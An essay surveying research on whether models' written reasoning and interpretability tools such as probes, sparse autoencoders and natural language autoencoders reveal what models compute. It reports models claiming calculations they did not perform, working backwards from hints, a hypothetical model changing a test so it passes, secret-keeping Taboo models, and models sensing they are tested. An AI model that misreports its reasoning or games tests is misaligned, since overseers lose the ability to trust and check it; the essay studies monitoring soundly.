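*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which this seems to happen. (Tokens are the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes.) The researchers trained small networks to find paths through mazes. Each training example had a maze, a step-by-step record of a standard program searching it, and the path the program found. The networks learned to write a search record and then a path.

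The researchers trained some networks on swapped records, pairing each maze with the record of a search through a different maze. These networks found correct paths about as often as the others, and sometimes more often. Accuracy fell only when the training examples mixed correct and swapped records. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that the networks need a consistent pattern to follow, whether or not it makes sense.

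The length of the text can also mislead. A network trained on complicated mazes often wrote extremely long records for an empty grid, where it only had to cross open space. An observer who judged difficulty from length, as people did with Alex's pauses over the Rush Hour puzzles, would conclude the empty grid was very hard. In another of the group's studies, people who saw a model's reasoning or a summary of it were more likely to accept wrong answers than people who saw only the answer.

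Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that users should stop treating these texts as thoughts and check the answers instead. *Beyond Semantics* (2025), from the same line of experiments, adds that relying on the texts for safety monitoring seems unwise without better evidence that they match the model's internal computations.

The maze experiments show that a text can be useful without being meaningful, but they don't show that this is typical. The networks learned only from search records, whereas a general language model has learned from human writing, in which a step is usually related to the conclusion. Other researchers, including Bowen Baker and colleagues, argue that written reasoning can help people notice bad behaviour even if it doesn't exactly describe the model's computation. For example, if a model writes "I'll change the test so that it passes", its users have good reason to check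 the test.

Anthropic describes cases where Claude's written reasoning matched its internal computation and cases where it apparently didn't. When Claude was asked for the square root of 0.64, its written reasoning included finding the square root of 64, and features for that step were active inside the model. When asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers could find no trace of it. Given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint to find steps that would lead to that answer. A reader may not be able to tell from the text alone whether the model's reasoning is accurate or invented.

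### A log of a model's thoughts

Written reasoning is the model's own account. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that a separate system should keep a record by examining the model from outside. He calls this thought logging. The logger would receive the facts about the model's computations, and perhaps about its surroundings, and would list its propositional attitudes as they changed. His example is a model playing chess, whose log might contain these entries:

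| Attitude | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | To win this game |
| Judgement, with probability 0.8 | Moving the queen to f8 will win |
| Goal | To move the queen to f8 |
| Action | Moving the queen to f8 |

Both columns matter because expecting a war is different from wanting one. The content also has to be a whole proposition, because "kill humans" and "don't kill humans" both contain the concepts of killing and humans.

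A complete log of a system's attitudes would be impossible. If a system believes that it is raining, it arguably also believes that it is raining or it is Tuesday, that it is raining or it is Wednesday, and so on without end. Chalmers therefore suggests logging only the attitudes active at the time, or the most significant ones. He expects the project to take decades, and in early 2025 he assessed how far existing methods could contribute to it.

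A probe is a small program that researchers train to detect one thing from a network's activations. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves in the board game Othello, then trained probes to identify which squares held black or white discs. The probes succeeded, although nobody had shown the network a board. When the researchers changed the activations so that a probe detected a white disc instead of a black one, the network chose moves that fit the changed board.

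Chalmers regards this change as important evidence, because a probe can pick up a correlation that the network never uses. But training a probe requires someone to choose each proposition in advance and know when it is true, which is easy for Othello and hard for most real situations. It is also unclear how to train a probe for goals unless we already know the model's goals.

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild another network's activations using only a few of its many units at a time. Researchers don't have to list in advance what it should look for. In one that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, about 100 of 34 million units were active at a time, and just under half of the units seemed to have a recognisable meaning. When researchers amplified the unit for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept talking about the bridge.

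A list of active units could reveal something nobody had thought to test for, but it would mostly be a list of concepts, without the relations between them. "Greg", "Anna", "Italy" and "France" could all be on the list without showing who lives where. Jiahai Feng and colleagues have begun to address this with probes that detect names, countries and which of them the model has linked. The units' labels can also be misleading. One unit is active when the model flatters its user, but a person can flatter someone without thinking about flattery, so the unit doesn't show that the model has the concept.

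Chains of thought already consist of sentences and sometimes state goals and probabilities, so at best they would be a ready-made log of a model's thoughts. Chalmers objects that they are often inaccurate, leave out a great deal, and play no role in systems that work without them.

### Whether there is one correct log

Chalmers starts from Lewis's version of radical interpretation. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, argues that thought logging inherits the main difficulty of radical interpretation. If several incompatible interpretations of a system are equally good, interpretivism implies that there is no unique sequence of thoughts to record. The log would then depend partly on choices made by the logger's designer. The abstract concludes that we must either give up interpretivism or find constraints strict enough to leave only one interpretation.

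Chalmers asks whether a language model makes judgements about the world or only about words. Developers first train the model to predict words, and most of what it does is produce more words. If it completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", a logger could record either a judgement about France or a judgement that "Paris" is the most likely next word. Chalmers thinks language models can represent at least the structure of the world beyond words, and tests may support one entry over the other. If changing the model's activations made it both complete the sentence differently and recommend flights to a different city, a judgement about France would be the better description.

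Such tests rule out some logs, but nobody has shown that they would always leave only one acceptable log. That matters more for some entries than for others. Two loggers might disagree about whether a chess program wants to win or only to make the moves a winner would make, and still agree that it rates Qf8 above every alternative. This coarser entry is enough for many purposes.

It is also doubtful that a log should consist of propositions. While the model was adding, one of its features represented a total near 92. The obvious entry, "The sum is near 92," raises the same difficulty as Beck's rat, which pressed a lever about eight times. It also seems wrong to say that the model judged the sum to be near 92 and then changed its mind, because this estimate was only one of the inputs to its answer.

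Chalmers allows for such cases by widening the idea of an attitude to include map-like representations and others that no sentence expresses, and he accepts that a log may need new notation. He also thinks that better categories may replace familiar ones such as belief, but that we will still need something like goals and models of the world to explain what AI systems do. This reply is sensible, but the further the notation departs from ordinary sentences, the less the people who wanted to read the log will learn from it.

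### Rival explanations of the same network

A logger would also need a correct account of the mechanism. In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues asked whether only one explanation of a network's mechanism can meet the usual standards. They trained very small networks on logical functions such as exclusive OR so they could list every candidate explanation.

They tried the field's two main strategies. The first is to find a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces its behaviour by itself, and then interpret it. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that one circuit could have several interpretations, much as the same gate can be read as an AND or an OR. The second strategy is to start with an algorithm and look for activations that match its steps. Several algorithms fitted the same network, and one algorithm could fit it in several places.

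Further experiments can break some of these ties. Two circuits may match the whole network on every input, including noisy ones, yet respond differently when a researcher changes a value inside them. The circuit that responds more like the whole network is then the better explanation. Méloux and colleagues also point out that we may not need a unique explanation if the ones we have predict what the network will do and show how to change it.

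Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark, who studied addition in other language models, described numbers as positions on several clocks that go round every 2, 5, 10 or 100 steps, so that adding means turning the hands. On a ten-step clock, 6 + 9 ends at 5, the result Lindsey and colleagues attributed to a table of last digits. These may be two descriptions of similar mechanisms, and neither includes carrying the 1. So we can be fairly sure that the model's reply about its method was wrong without knowing which description of the real method is best.

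### Putting activations into words

In 2026 a new kind of tool began to produce something closer to a readable log. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two modified copies of the model they want to study:

1. The verbaliser receives the activations from one layer at one point in a text, and describes them in a few short paragraphs.
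2. The reconstructor reads only this description and tries to reproduce the activations.
3. Training adjusts both copies to bring the reconstruction closer to the original.

On a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average and 1 is perfect, the reconstructions scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The researchers applied the tool to a rhyming couplet. The first line ends with "grab it", and Claude Opus 4.6 ends the second with "rabbit". The verbaliser's description mentioned a rabbit at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers then changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse and its carrots to cheese. They used the reconstructor to work out how the activations should change to match, and made that change in the model. About half the time, the rhyme changed as intended, usually to "mouse" or "house".

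This supports the claim that the model was planning to write "rabbit". But the same description mentioned a white jacket and someone painting in the summer, neither of which was in the couplet. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbaliser makes things up. They find that it is usually right about the theme but less reliable about details. Given a text about a dynasty, for example, it may name a king whom the text never mentions. They therefore look for themes that recur in several descriptions.

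We can easily catch a false claim about the text by reading it, but we can't check claims about the model's thoughts this way, and those are the claims we wanted the tool for. As with the brain decoders that add details of their own, such as kites and giraffes, we need to know which details came from the activations and which from the program that put them into words.

### Where the details come from

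Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction doesn't show that the verbaliser's description is true. The reconstructor needs a description that picks out the right activations, and a false description can do that, just as "the man drinking champagne" may pick out the right guest even if his glass contains water. The verbaliser and reconstructor also learn together, so the reconstructor isn't an independent check. If the verbaliser regularly used a misleading phrase for a certain state, the reconstructor would learn to reconstruct that state from the phrase.

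Some evidence supports these worries. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses a similar tool by Slava Chalnev. The tool's descriptions picked out the right activations from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but simple probes classified the same activations better. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that as training went on, the reconstructions kept improving but the descriptions became less informative about the mathematical techniques a model might be using and about when a book was written.

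A verbaliser may also be recovering the text the model was reading rather than what the model made of it. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested earlier verbalisers and found that, for some tasks, they could do as well from the original text as from the activations. Success at those tasks is therefore not evidence that a verbaliser has found anything the model was thinking.

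To rule this out, researchers can keep the text the same and change the model. They can do this with *Taboo* models, each trained to keep a particular word secret. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test with three such models built from the same original, each with a different secret word. All three received the same text, but the verbaliser gave a different answer for each. The text can't explain the difference, and the verbaliser had trained only on the original model, so the information must have come from the activations. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of models with a secret word, and recovered the word from the difference in most cases.

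Like the kite-colour test, this one shows whether a specific detail came from inside the system, and here it did. But the researchers had planted the word and knew what to look for, and a model trained to hide one word may represent it unusually strongly.

Even a detail that comes from the activations may not have been one of the model's thoughts. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B, a small model, to identify writers' native languages from their English essays. It usually did better when given the verbaliser's descriptions of its own activations than when given the essays. The model may have already recognised the native language but been unable to report it, or its activations may have contained only some odd phrasing, from which the verbaliser, a trained copy of the same model, inferred the language.

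The same doubt applies to one of the main uses of these tools, finding out whether a model suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions mention testing more often when the model is reading a test than when it is reading real conversations, and less often after someone has rewritten the test to look more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state that reflected only how artificial the text was would change in the same way. We could distinguish the two explanations by using obviously artificial texts that are clearly not tests, and tests that look entirely natural.

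Bazzani and Mossing tried to make the descriptions more accurate by adding a short final stage of training, in which another language model rewarded verifiably true claims and penalised verifiably false ones. This made the checkable claims considerably more accurate. When they used the same rewards throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. The rewards can't directly correct claims that nobody can check, and a verbaliser that has become reliable about the text may seem more reliable about the model's thoughts than it is.

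Suppose we applied such a tool to 36 + 59, and the verbaliser's output described the model as carrying the 1. This description would be wrong about the method, but it might still greatly help the reconstructor pick out the right activations, because people carry a 1 only when the last digits add up to 10 or more, as they do here. It would also match our expectations and the model's own explanation, so we would have little reason to doubt it until someone replaced 6 + 9 with 9 + 9 inside the model and saw which digits changed.
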